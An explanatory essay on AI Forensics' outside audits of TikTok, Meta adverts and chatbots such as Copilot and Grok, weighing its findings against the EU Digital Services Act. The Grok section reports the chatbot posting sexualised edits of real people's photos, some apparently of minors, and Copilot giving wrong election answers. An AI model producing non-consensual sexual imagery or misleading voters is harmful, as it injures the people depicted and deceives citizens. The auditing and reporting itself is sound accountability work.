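# AI Forensics and the case for auditing AI from outside

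## Why AI Forensics audits without permission

AI Forensics is a European non-profit that tests the algorithms of large technology platforms and, since 2023, AI chatbots. It works without the cooperation of the companies it studies and passes its findings to journalists and regulators. Claudio Agosti and Marc Faddoul founded it in 2021, according to AI Forensics' *About Us*. Agosti, an Italian privacy activist, had started its predecessor, Tracking Exposed, in 2016. Faddoul had designed algorithms professionally, then studied YouTube's recommender system (the algorithm that chooses and ranks what a user sees) at Berkeley. Tracking Exposed wound down in early 2023 and completed its transition into AI Forensics that May. *Everything I've learned about holding algorithmic power to account* (Agosti, 2023) gives the fullest explanation of why the group works as it does, but it is a founder's account,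 so its claims about impact need checking.

The group's basic tool is the adversarial audit, which tests a system on data that the auditors gather without help from the company that runs it. "Adversarial" refers only to this lack of cooperation, not to an attack on the model.

AI Forensics' *Annual Report 2023* divides the work into three steps: collecting evidence, interpreting it, and testifying, which includes press coverage, hearings and advice to policymakers. The hope is that a regulator, or a company under public pressure, will then change something. This process rests on several assumptions. Collecting evidence only helps if the researchers' accounts are shown roughly what ordinary users see. Interpretation requires working back from a system's outputs to a cause, which might be a policy, a bug or the users' own behaviour. Published findings have to reach people with power while the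 findings are still true, preferably with their caveats. Those people must then be able to make the company act in a way that leaves users better off.

### Collecting evidence from outside

Suppose researchers want to know whether YouTube recommends more diet videos to people who have watched a few. They can use scraping, where a program repeatedly loads YouTube's pages and saves what appears. They can also set up sock puppet accounts, which are profiles they run themselves. For example, they might create two accounts that are identical except that one spends an hour watching diet videos. If the recommendations then differ by more than chance, the viewing history is the likely reason. Sock puppets are easy to control but slightly unrealistic. A third method is data donation, in which a few hundred real viewers install a browser extension that records what YouTube shows them. Donors have real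 histories and habits, but they are volunteers, and the researchers control nothing about them. In practice the methods overlap, since researchers still have to scrape what a sock puppet sees.

These methods are laborious. Agosti writes that the early work was limited by how many people would install the extension and how many sock puppets the team could manage "without losing our minds". The Mozilla Foundation, one of the group's funders, notes in a profile of it that platforms can also detect and block sock puppets. By 2023 AI Forensics had automated its puppet accounts and could set their apparent location. It had also added support for phones, because a platform's app often behaves differently from its browser version.

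AI Forensics was founded on the principle that platforms cannot be trusted to "mark their own homework". The companies' incentives alone would justify checking their data, not avoiding it. The better evidence for working without it comes from YouTube, which had an API (application programming interface, the official channel for outside programs to request data) that listed the videos it recommended. Agosti's team compared those lists with the recommendations on users' screens and found that only a small part matched. He gives no figure, and the gap need not mean deceit, since a generic list will differ from a personalised one. But anyone who relied on the API would have been studying recommendations that few viewers ever got.

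Official channels often leave out recommendations altogether. AI Forensics says that official APIs lack the data points needed to study how recommendations behave, and that their data is less certain to be intact than data taken from the screen. Agosti adds that researchers who depend on company data tend to study what people post and click, "a way to study people, and not platforms". Companies can also withdraw access, as when X, then Twitter, ended its free research API in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

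AI Forensics goes too far, though, when it says its own methods "guarantee the integrity" of the data. A recording of a feed shows what one account saw but not why. In an early Facebook study, the group found the centre-left newspaper *La Repubblica* in users' feeds whatever their political leanings, and suspected a hidden list of credible news sources. Agosti considers this confirmed by a 2021 book in which the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang reported that Facebook kept secret quality scores for publishers. The passage he quotes confirms that the scores existed, but it concerns an emergency change to the feed after an election and doesn't connect the scores to *La Repubblica* or to Italy.

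### Does the Digital Services Act make this unnecessary?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) was supposed to open up some of this data. Its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU population each month, about 45 million people. As Peers (2026) summarises in *Digital Services Act*, these companies must identify and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as damage to elections, public health or children. They must also undergo independent audits, offer at least one recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling, publish an archive of adverts and give researchers access to data. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 it extended the duties to ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine. Companies still partly judge themselves, because they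 write their own risk assessments before outside auditors review the safeguards, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers data that is already public on the platform, and researchers at non-profits may use it, as the Romanian regulator ANCOM explains in *Researchers' access to data*. The second covers internal data and is open only to "vetted" researchers. Before a company has to hand over this data, a national regulator checks the applicant's affiliation with a research organisation, independence from commercial interests and data security.

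The vetted route opened at the end of October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Four months later, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had still approved no request for internal data, according to notes published on 16 September (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

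In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one team describes being refused access to TikTok data. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal appeared, and received an answer about 80 working days later, on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of seven criteria, including proof of independence and of data security. Two members of the team had already taken part in a pilot on how the procedure should work.

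Access under the DSA would leave gaps even if the procedure ran smoothly. According to Bruns's account of the talk, researchers need a separate application for every platform and may study only systemic risks on the very largest services. They also have to guess what internal data exists before they can request it, because the catalogues that companies must publish are superficial so far. Weller concluded that researchers have to combine this access with scraping and data donation.

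The objection is still partly right. Internal records of how a company profiles users, or of which posts its systems flag, would answer the "why" questions that outside observation leaves open. The Commission has also enforced the public-data route, fining X, and AI Forensics says it occasionally uses official access. But as of September 2026, the legal right to internal data has produced no data. If it starts to work, it will be a slow second source of evidence.

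### Five attempts at changing platforms

In 2016, Agosti had a different theory of change. He thought that if people could see how platforms profiled them, they would make better choices and regulators would write better laws. Tracking Exposed built free tools for that purpose and used them on Facebook during the 2017 French and 2018 Italian elections. The tools let people compare what Facebook showed to different users, but Agosti concluded that such discoveries would not change Facebook's power or its business model.

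Next the group tried to increase the number of researchers doing this work. With a European Research Council grant won in 2018, it adapted its tools for academics and ran week-long courses, training about 250 people by Agosti's count. He credits them with at least 20 articles and 11 academic papers, but says the platforms did not change their behaviour.

The group then turned to litigation. It believed it had found many breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and won funding to bring cases against two platforms. After two years, Agosti judged the litigation inconclusive. By the time the team had documented a violation to the standard a court needs, the platform had changed and a new violation had replaced it. He compares this to a game of whack-a-mole "where the mole always wins". AI Forensics therefore leaves lawsuits to specialist organisations and offers them evidence and technical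 help. Agosti's judgment rests on very few cases, and an action against Pornhub was still under way when he wrote. The slowness of litigation also matters less when a platform's practice stays the same for years.

The group then tried to bypass the platforms with YouChoose, a browser tool that replaced YouTube's recommendations with ones that video makers had picked. The tool worked, but it remained a proof of concept because the team didn't know how to market a product to a mass audience.

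The press was the only option left, so the group hired a communications consultant, Louise Doherty, and began writing reports for journalists and policymakers instead of for academic journals. Russia invaded Ukraine at about the same time.

### TikTok in Russia, 2022

On 4 March 2022 Russia made spreading "fake" news about its army a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Two days later TikTok announced it was suspending livestreams and new uploads in the country. Salvatore Romano, head of research at Tracking Exposed, was already monitoring TikTok's For You feed, its main stream of recommended videos, from a laptop in Padua. Then the scrapers that used Russian internet addresses began to fail.

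The team looked into the failure and published within about a week. Romano, Faddoul and colleagues (2022), in *TikTok content restriction in Russia*, loaded TikTok through Russian connections and found that accounts from outside Russia showed no videos, including those of the BBC, the World Health Organization, the ten most-followed TikTokers and TikTok's own main account. TikTok had announced a stop to new uploads but had not said it would remove foreign accounts' videos. Its servers still answered requests from Russia and returned each account's description without the videos. From this, the researchers could soundly conclude that the filtering was happening inside TikTok's own service, unlike Russia's block on Facebook.

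The report's claim that Russians had lost 95% of TikTok's content made the headlines, but it is less reliable because it was inferred from audience size, without a count of videos. Russia had about 5% of TikTok's users, and the estimate assumes that foreigners had made the other 95% of the videos. Russians had noticed the block within minutes, as VICE reported. The audit added systematic evidence and attributed the block to TikTok.

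The same researchers found that accounts posting pro-war propaganda were still getting new videos past the upload ban, and one had collected over six million views with eight of them. Their follow-up a month later, Tracking Exposed's *Pro-war content dominates on TikTok in Russia* (2022), found that in a sample of hashtags, 58% of war-related posts were pro-war before the ban and 93.5% after it. That is about 1.4 pro-war posts for every anti-war one before the ban, and about 14 after.

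The press release blamed TikTok's botched ban for the shift, but the data can't establish that. The criminal law and the ban came two days apart, and Russians facing prison had good reason to drop anti-war hashtags whatever TikTok did. The Washington Post's *TikTok created an alternate universe just for Russia* (2022) reports that the researchers acknowledged this and that they had tracked only six popular hashtags on each side. In the Mozilla Foundation's *One year of holding TikTok accountable*, Faddoul later said that most content before the ban had been against the war, although his own group's figure was 42%.

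In August, the group used a sock puppet account in Russia to open the profile page of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and found no recent videos. After the account followed Sputnik, a video from May appeared in its For You feed, although TikTok's ban should have kept it out. Tracking Exposed's *Shadow-promotion* (2022) named this "shadow-promotion". The word implies intent, which the test can't show. If TikTok had applied a filter to profile pages and forgotten to apply it to the feed, the result would look the same from outside. The group said it did not know why this was happening.

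The record is more mixed than Agosti's claim that the reports forced TikTok to "change or clarify" its content policy each time. When asked about the March report, TikTok only pointed to its 6 March statement, according to *TikTok's ban on foreign content in Russia* (Bateman, 2022). In April it told the Post that it had blocked all foreign content, and on 30 June it said so in a published enforcement report. That was a real clarification, but journalists got it after the researchers' own questions had failed to. Euronews' article on the August findings, *TikTok is still promoting banned Russian content to users, says report* (2022), included no response from TikTok.

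The only visible change in the service came around 25 March, ten days after the first report, when new uploads from Russia stopped completely. The timing fits Agosti's story, but VICE had already exposed the loophole on 11 March, and TikTok told the Post that it had changed nothing since 6 March and was still working on enforcement. The result also doesn't look like a gain for Russian users, since the pro-war videos stayed up, the foreign accounts stayed hidden, and nobody in Russia could now post anything new. Tracking Exposed had asked TikTok to explain the block and provide an open API, and got only a late, partial explanation.

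Agosti writes that the reports prompted six US senators to send TikTok's chief executive an official letter "summoning him to clarify and fix its policies", and paved the way for the congressional hearings of 2023. In the letter, dated 17 June 2022, the senators, led by Steve Daines, cite Tracking Exposed by name and repeat its figure (U.S. Senate, 2022). They also cite the Post, VICE and TechCrunch, which supports Agosti's view that press coverage carries findings further. They ask for information under six headings, including whether TikTok will remove Russian state media and what it has done about the pro-war videos, but they do not summon the chief executive. They also omit the hashtag caveat and give 93% as the pro-war share of all new Russian uploads about the conflict.

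TikTok replied that it looked forward to answering the senators' questions, according to the Reuters story in Cyprus Mail's *U.S. senators press TikTok on whether it allows Russian pro-war propaganda* (2022). The same story reports that senators had already questioned TikTok in October 2021 about data collection and Chinese government access, months before Tracking Exposed published anything on Russia. The Mozilla Foundation repeats the claim that the reports paved the way for the hearings, but it paid for part of the work and offers no further evidence. The audits may have added to the pressure, but nothing in the letter or the coverage shows that they caused the hearings.

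The case does give good reason to audit without permission, because of speed and scope. An application that took 80 working days, like the refused one above, would have kept the researchers waiting from early March until late June. And the DSA grants access only for research on risks within the EU, so a study of what Russians could see might not have qualified. In 2022, no one who acted on Tracking Exposed's findings had the power to do more than ask. By 2023, when AI Forensics turned to its first chatbot, Microsoft Copilot, the DSA had given the European Commission that power.

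## From TikTok's feed to chatbot answers

AI Forensics kept studying TikTok while moving into chatbots. In 2023 it was a technical partner in a study of what the For You feed shows to teenagers who seem interested in mental health. Amnesty International led the study and published the results that November in *Driven into the Darkness* (2023). Amnesty and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute, an American research group, programmed the test accounts.

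### Posing as 13-year-olds on TikTok

The researchers set up 40 sock puppet accounts with a stated age of 13, the youngest TikTok allows. Half were in the United States and half in Kenya. Each account scrolled through the For You feed for just under an hour a day for ten days, following one of four scripts. Under each script, the account rewatched videos with certain words or hashtags and skipped the rest. The scripts simulated different levels of interest in mental health, including none.

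After five or six hours, almost half of the videos shown to the interested accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful. That was roughly ten times as many as the uninterested accounts got. The team also reviewed 540 videos by hand and classified 17% of those from the first hour as harmful, compared with 44% of those from the tenth.

The comparison with the uninterested accounts is the best part of the study, because those accounts had the same stated age as the others but differed in what they rewatched. The Kenyan half is weaker, since the analysis included only 11 of its 20 accounts. Another reasonable objection is that a script rewatches sad videos more persistently than most teenagers would. Amnesty argues that a human would get such a feed sooner, because humans are better than a script at picking out relevant videos.

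Researchers tested this by scrolling manually. On the Philippine account, 58% of the recommendations from the twelfth minute on were about anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide. The American account reached a similar level in under three minutes, and the Kenyan one took 20 minutes and then reached 72%. Each figure comes from one account in one hour-long session. AI Forensics' *TikTok's Role in Youth Mental Health* (2023) lists only these manual results as its findings and leaves out the tenfold difference, which is much better evidence.

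None of this measures harm to anyone's health. Amnesty also ran a survey, focus groups and interviews with more than 300 children and young people in Kenya and the Philippines. One student in Manila with bipolar disorder described his feed as a spiral that took over when he felt low. His account makes the harm plausible, but someone who feels low may linger on sad videos, so we can't tell from it how much was due to the feed and how much to the illness.

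On 6 November 2026, about three years later, the European Commission reached a similar view of the feed. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026) describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed shows users who are interested in one kind of video more and more of the same. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

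*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials obtained internal documents from TikTok and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because their case was about repetition. One official said the testing had not required access to the exact algorithm. The Commission also found that refreshing the feed, which TikTok had described to Amnesty in 2023 as one of its safeguards, helps only briefly.

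Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok's main safeguard, "dispersion", is supposed to break up runs of similar videos that are within the rules. Yet in its own risk assessment, TikTok justifies rating the remaining risk as medium by citing how many rule-breaking videos it removed. Auditors can't tell from that number whether a user still gets a fifth video in a row on the same sad theme, but they can check with a sock puppet account.

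No available evidence shows that the audit led to the Commission's finding. Amnesty International published a follow-up, *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), with automated testing by researchers at Northeastern University, and its French section asked the Commission to use the new evidence in its investigation. But neither the Commission's announcement nor Martin's report mentions either study, and officials said they had spent two and a half years building their own testing tools. The finding is also provisional, because TikTok can still challenge the evidence. The company has called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

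### Why chatbots, and why Copilot

A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot writes the answer itself, so the company behind the chatbot influences both what users read and what they never see. This is AI Forensics' main reason for treating chatbots as new gatekeepers of information. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) make the argument most fully in *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"*. They cite an estimate that 15 million American adults used generative AI as their main search tool in 2024, but concede that public data can't show that chatbots have replaced ordinary search.

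Auditing chatbots was also practical because AI Forensics could reuse the software behind its automated puppet accounts, with an added step that typed a question into the chatbot.

The first target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, which searches the web and summarises the results with links to its sources. In 2023 AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, used automated browsers in several places in Switzerland and Germany to ask Bing Chat about elections. The browsers had no personal history that Microsoft could use to tailor the answers, and the team compared answers over time. Software extracted the main text of each answer, and the two organisations assessed it with a network of experts on the local context, finding factual errors in about a third of the answers.

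The experts were the main expense. A program can log which videos a feed shows, but Amnesty's team still had to decide which ones were harmful. To find an error in a chatbot's answer, someone has to know the correct answer for that country and date. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, so auditors have to ask it repeatedly and check every answer to estimate how often users get bad ones.

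An error rate of one third is still bad for a tool that people might consult before voting. But the auditors chose the questions, so the figure doesn't measure how often voters actually received wrong answers. It also combines small slips with errors that could deprive someone of their vote, and it applies to a 2023 product that Microsoft has changed many times since.

AI Forensics says the Commission cited the report in its draft guidelines on protecting elections. This claim of influence is more specific and easier to check than the one about the congressional hearings on TikTok. In the final guidelines, from spring 2024, the Commission treated AI-generated content as a source of systemic risk to elections. In March 2024 it asked Bing and seven other large services how they were handling that risk, and in May it demanded internal documents from Bing. Microsoft's answers are not public,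 and as of December 2025 Çetin and colleagues knew of no formal investigation.

### What happened when the chatbots stopped answering

Microsoft reacted much faster to a television programme. In spring 2024 AI Forensics worked with *Nieuwsuur*, a Dutch current affairs show, to test whether Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT would write campaign strategies for the European elections in June, including ways to discourage people from voting. The results came out on 3 May. Microsoft promised safeguards, and by 9 May it had confirmed that Copilot was blocking all election-related questions.

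The next study, AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024), published in July, measured how well such blocks worked. It reported that Gemini refused to answer 98% of election questions and Copilot 50%, while ChatGPT's website had no extra election moderation. The study calls the share of questions refused "moderation consistency".

*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) describes the full method. For Copilot, the team wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about the European elections and half about the American one. They translated the questions into nine other languages and asked each version twice, for a total of 2,000 automated queries. For Gemini and ChatGPT, they typed in 100 queries by hand, in five languages. The 98% and 50% figures therefore come from different tests, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because Copilot's published figures for those same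 five languages still average about 50%.

The team also worked out roughly where the blocking happened. Normal answers and refusals arrived in different parts of Copilot's page code, and the refusals always used the same wording. This suggests that a separate moderation layer, a set of filters and rules around the language model, was stopping the answer before users could see it. Gemini's web version had such a block, but its API did not. Anyone who studied Gemini only through the API would have missed the safeguard, much as YouTube's API gave a misleading picture of its recommendations.

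Copilot's block depended heavily on language. On questions about the European elections, it stopped 90% of prompts in English, 80% in Polish and 72% in French, but only 28% in German. German has far more speakers in the EU than Polish, so audience size can't explain the difference. The block also stopped only 28% of prompts in Dutch, although a Dutch programme had prompted Copilot's block.

The researchers then changed single keywords in otherwise identical prompts, using the same logic as a test with two sock puppets that differ in one habit. Across five languages, Copilot blocked 91% of prompts with American election terms and 72% of those with European ones. In Dutch, the figures were 74% and 39%. The test establishes that the wording triggered the block, but not why Microsoft's filter was less sensitive to European terms. The researchers leave open whether the differences between languages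 came from missing data, a technical oversight or a decision.

Stanusch and colleagues think more blocking is better, at least on critical topics and until companies have another safeguard that works. They point out that ChatGPT, which mostly answered, wrongly stated that no EU country has compulsory voting. Copilot's block also sent people to Bing's ordinary search results, so they still had a source of information.

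But the same paper acknowledges that filters also stop harmless answers, and here they could stop many. If a third of answers contain errors, blocking every answer removes up to two sound ones for each faulty one. The case for blocking weakens as chatbots become more accurate, and the study gives no error rate for the answers that got through. Refusals are much easier to count than errors because they use a fixed text and don't require an expert to identify, but a refusal rate can't show whether voters ended up better informed.

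Three months after the first tests, the team asked Copilot 50 of the questions about the European elections again, in four languages. The refusal rate had dropped from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. It was now roughly 30% in all four languages, so the gaps between them had mostly closed. The researchers found the change by chance.

They describe it as a decline, and it may have been one. But Microsoft had only confirmed the block in May, so the second round probably took place in August or later, after the European elections. Microsoft could have relaxed the block because those elections were over. Questions about the American election, which was still ahead, would have helped test that explanation, but the second round left them out. The second round was also done by hand, while the main test was automated. The episode does show that a company can change what a chatbot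 tells voters without announcing it, and that an audit of a chatbot can go out of date within a few months.

### Which law covers a chatbot?

Regulators can act on such findings only if a law applies to the product. Çetin and colleagues argue that chatbots used for search fall between two EU laws. The DSA grew out of rules for services that carry other people's content, and it requires the largest of them to keep managing risks while they operate. The AI Act treats an AI system as a product whose maker should deal with dangers before it goes on sale, and it places extra duties on the makers of the most capable models. A chatbot's answer is not another user's post, and its faults may depend on an election called after the model was trained.

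Another AI Forensics project from 2025 illustrates the difficulty. The group combined its work on feeds and generative AI to study TikTok accounts that post AI-generated videos. The DSA covers those videos whatever tool made them, because users upload them to a platform. It would be much harder to decide whether the DSA covers an identical video that a chatbot made for one person who never posted it.

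Whether the DSA's duties apply to a chatbot also depends on how the company packages it. Copilot was part of Bing, which the Commission had designated as a very large search engine in April 2023, so the duties to assess and reduce risks applied to it. But Microsoft argued in a 2025 transparency report that Copilot's filters were not "content moderation" in the DSA's sense, because no user had provided the content. OpenAI, which supplied the model, had made most of the training decisions.

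Gemini had its own web address outside Google Search, which left its status unclear. In March 2025, Google added AI Overviews, summaries written with Gemini's technology, to its European search results. Çetin and colleagues suggest that Google may have kept Gemini separate to limit its obligations. They offer no direct evidence of that motive, and companies have ordinary product reasons to give a chatbot its own page.

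ChatGPT was the hardest case because it was a standalone product, not part of any designated service. The authors expected its model to count as posing systemic risk under the AI Act, whose main test is the amount of computation used in training. They also wanted DSA-style oversight of information harms, however a company deploys its chatbot. They slightly overstate the gap in the AI Act. As they note, the Act's examples of systemic risk include harm to democratic processes, so the makers of such models can't ignore elections. But the Act has no routine for checking what a chatbot tells people in the week before a vote.

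The counter-argument is that the DSA covered chatbots all along. It defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", which need not mean a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (February 2026) argued that the Commission should therefore look at what ChatGPT does and designate it as a search engine. Çetin and colleagues had also called this a strong argument, so the two sides were closer than the talk of a regulatory gap suggests and disagreed mainly about whether existing law was enough.

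In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function alone, well above the threshold of 45 million. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* (2025) reported that the Commission was still "assessing" the figure.

The European Commission decided ten months later. Its press release of 31 August, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (2026), confirms that ChatGPT is now a very large online search engine. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and adds that the DSA's general duties already applied to it. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter duties.

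The decision largely confirms the view that the DSA could reach ChatGPT without a new law. But it came almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, and in that time EU voters had a European election and many national ones. A chatbot with 40 million EU users would still not face the strictest duties, and one that doesn't search the web might not either.

It is also unclear how far the Commission will look into the training of the model behind ChatGPT, as opposed to the filters around it. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many such questions to be answered only as supervision gets under way. The stricter tier brings the DSA's data access rules, which will let researchers ask OpenAI which election questions its filters block, in which languages and since when. Until now they have had to find out by typing the questions in.

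## Evidence for regulators and the press: Meta's adverts and Grok's images

Some of the access that the DSA promised already works for adverts. In April 2024, two months before the European elections, AI Forensics used Meta's public advert archive to check whether the company was enforcing its rules on political advertising on Facebook and Instagram.

### Pro-Russian adverts on Meta

Meta requires advertisers to declare political adverts, which must carry a "paid by" label and may only target the advertiser's own country. Meta is supposed to catch undeclared ones. To measure how often it did, Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin (2024), in *No Embargo In Sight*, labelled more than 3,000 adverts by hand and trained a language model to recognise those that met Meta's definition of political. They then ran the model over 30 million adverts launched in 16 EU countries in January and February 2024.

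By the study's estimate, advertisers had left 66% of political adverts undeclared, and Meta caught fewer than 5% of these. It did best in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the study, where it caught 22.8%. Of the undeclared adverts Meta labelled as political, 60% didn't fit its own definition of a political advert.

The 5% figure depends on the model's accuracy. The model did well on test adverts (an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect), but those came from the same hand-labelled set. Most adverts in the archive sell ordinary goods. If the model wrongly flagged just 1% of 29 million such adverts, it would add 290,000 to the count of undeclared political adverts and make Meta look much worse than it was. A simpler check is less vulnerable to such errors. In France, 293 undeclared political adverts named President Macron, and Meta had caught 16.3% of them. That is better than 5%,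 but still poor for adverts that a keyword search could find.

The team also linked adverts that were copies, rewordings or translations of one another. This led them to Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation known since 2022 for imitating news websites. Between August 2023 and March 2024 it ran 3,826 adverts in France and Germany, many timed to the news. During the French farmers' protests, for example, it ran adverts saying that letting Ukraine into the EU would ruin French farming. Meta moderated fewer than 20% of the operation's adverts. EU DisinfoLab and several other groups had already exposed parts of the network, but Bouchaud and colleagues searched the whole archive and found that the network was five to ten times larger than anyone had reported.

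Their best-known number, a reach of 38 million accounts, is a sum over all the adverts, so an account that saw ten of them can count ten times. AI Forensics' *No Embargo In Sight* (2024) explains this in a footnote, but the report's web page gives the number as "38 million users" without the footnote. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) used leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm that the EU had sanctioned in July 2023, to estimate that the firm's adverts drew only about 123,000 clicks in the EU after the sanctions and earned Meta at least $338,000. An advert can work without a click, and the small number of clicks doesn't excuse Meta for taking the money, but it gives some support to Meta's view that the operation had little impact.

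AI Forensics distrusts official data, but this study relied entirely on data from Meta. The study even thanks Meta for its "diligent implementation" of the archive and complains that X's archive doesn't show what the adverts contain. Meta therefore got the bad headlines even though its archive was the more open one. An archive can also be incomplete. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a study that found that X's archive contained only 58% of the adverts shown to a sample of French users.

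### The Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, 13 days after AI Forensics published its report. AI Forensics says on its website that this happened "following our report", but the Commission had already sent Facebook six requests for information between October 2023 and mid-March 2024, so the report can't have started the case. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the decision to open proceedings drew on Meta's own risk assessment, its replies to those requests, public reports and the Commission's analysis. AI Forensics' study may have been among the public reports.

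The proceedings did not stop the adverts either. *Unchecked Political Ads* (2024), a study by CheckFirst with AI Forensics, found that Meta approved at least 275 more pro-Russian adverts in May 2024, which reached about three million accounts in four countries.

On 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the case, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against Meta over financial scam adverts. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post these adverts in bulk. AI Forensics had described this problem too, in the less well-known half of its report. It found that one scam network had reached at least 128 million accounts in two months, by the same kind of sum, and that Meta had moderated fewer than 0.1% of the network's adverts. The Commission says it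 used public outside evidence, along with complaints that reached it through the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, but it doesn't name any study in its announcement. The finding doesn't cover the pro-Russian adverts, and Meta can still contest it.

### Counting Grok's images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. In late 2025, users of X began replying to other people's photos and asking Grok to undress the people in them. Grok's account then posted the edited pictures publicly.

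On 2 January 2026, AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had generated, all dated from 25 December to 1 January. Bouchaud (2026) published the results three days later in *Grok Unleashed*. Almost all the mentions were replies, and 97.5% of those replies appeared under somebody else's post. A language model classed at least a quarter of the mentions as requests for images. AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), wrongly describes all 50,000 as image requests.

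A small version of Google's Gemini model then labelled each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. By its labels, 53% of the images, or about 10,600, showed someone in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions. The margin of error for that check is about ten percentage points either way, which is small enough to rule out a badly inaccurate classifier.

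It tells us almost nothing about children, though, because a random hundred images would include only about two labelled "18 or younger". About 400 images, or 2% of the full sample, had that label, and most were not sexualised. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young, which is 0.15% of the 20,000. That could be an undercount, since nobody reviewed the images of minors that Gemini had misclassified as adults, but some of the 30 may show 18-year-olds. The policy brief describes the 2% as people "appearing under 18" and mentions only in a footnote that they weren't necessarily in minimal attire.

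The 53% is also not a rate of abuse, because it includes men and would include anyone who asked for a swimsuit picture of themselves. The evidence that people were targeting others without consent comes from the replies and the requests Bouchaud read, many of which were sexual or degrading. He also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among the images.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported two larger estimates on 22 January in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. One was by the New York Times itself and the other by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse.

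| Who counted | Dates of images | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65% |

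The first two results are similar when both are expressed as a share of all images. If 53% of AI Forensics' images showed someone in minimal attire and 81% of those people were women, about 43% of all its images showed women in minimal attire, against the Times's 41%. The Center's share is higher partly because it counted sexual poses as well as clothing, and included everyone rather than only women. The widely reported totals come from multiplying these shares by the number of images Grok posted, which the Times put at 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. That gives 1.8 million sexualised images of women by the Times's count, and the Center estimated just over three million sexualised images of all kinds. AI Forensics published no total, and its sample mostly predates the peak.

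The figures for children are further apart. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, compared with AI Forensics' 30 in a sample of the same size, and scaled this up to more than 23,000. AI Forensics' rate would give about 6,600 for the same nine days. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it could come from the different dates, the broader definition or the way each group judged age. By December 2026 the higher estimate was being stated as fact. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, although the number is an extrapolation and the Center's definition included swimwear.

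### Who got X to act?

AI Forensics was neither the first nor the only group to raise the alarm. The main events, many of them from its own timeline, were:

- 31 December: Copyleaks, a company that makes software for detecting AI-generated content, warned about the images. The same day Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared.
- 2 January: French authorities opened an investigation after two members of parliament raised the issue.
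- 3 January: Reuters counted 102 public requests for bikini edits in ten minutes, according to Dawn's *From guardrails to gaslighting*.
- 5 January: AI Forensics published its first report.
- 7 January: Wired and AI Forensics reported that Grok's own website was producing far more explicit material than its account on X.
- 8 January: The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Around the same time, X limited image generation to paying subscribers.
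- 12 January: The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.
- 15 January: X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing.
- 26 January: The Commission opened a formal investigation.

When AI Forensics sampled the images again on 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% showed people in minimal attire. The group took this as a sign that X had added safeguards, which seems likely. The paywall may also have contributed, because it changed who was requesting images. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

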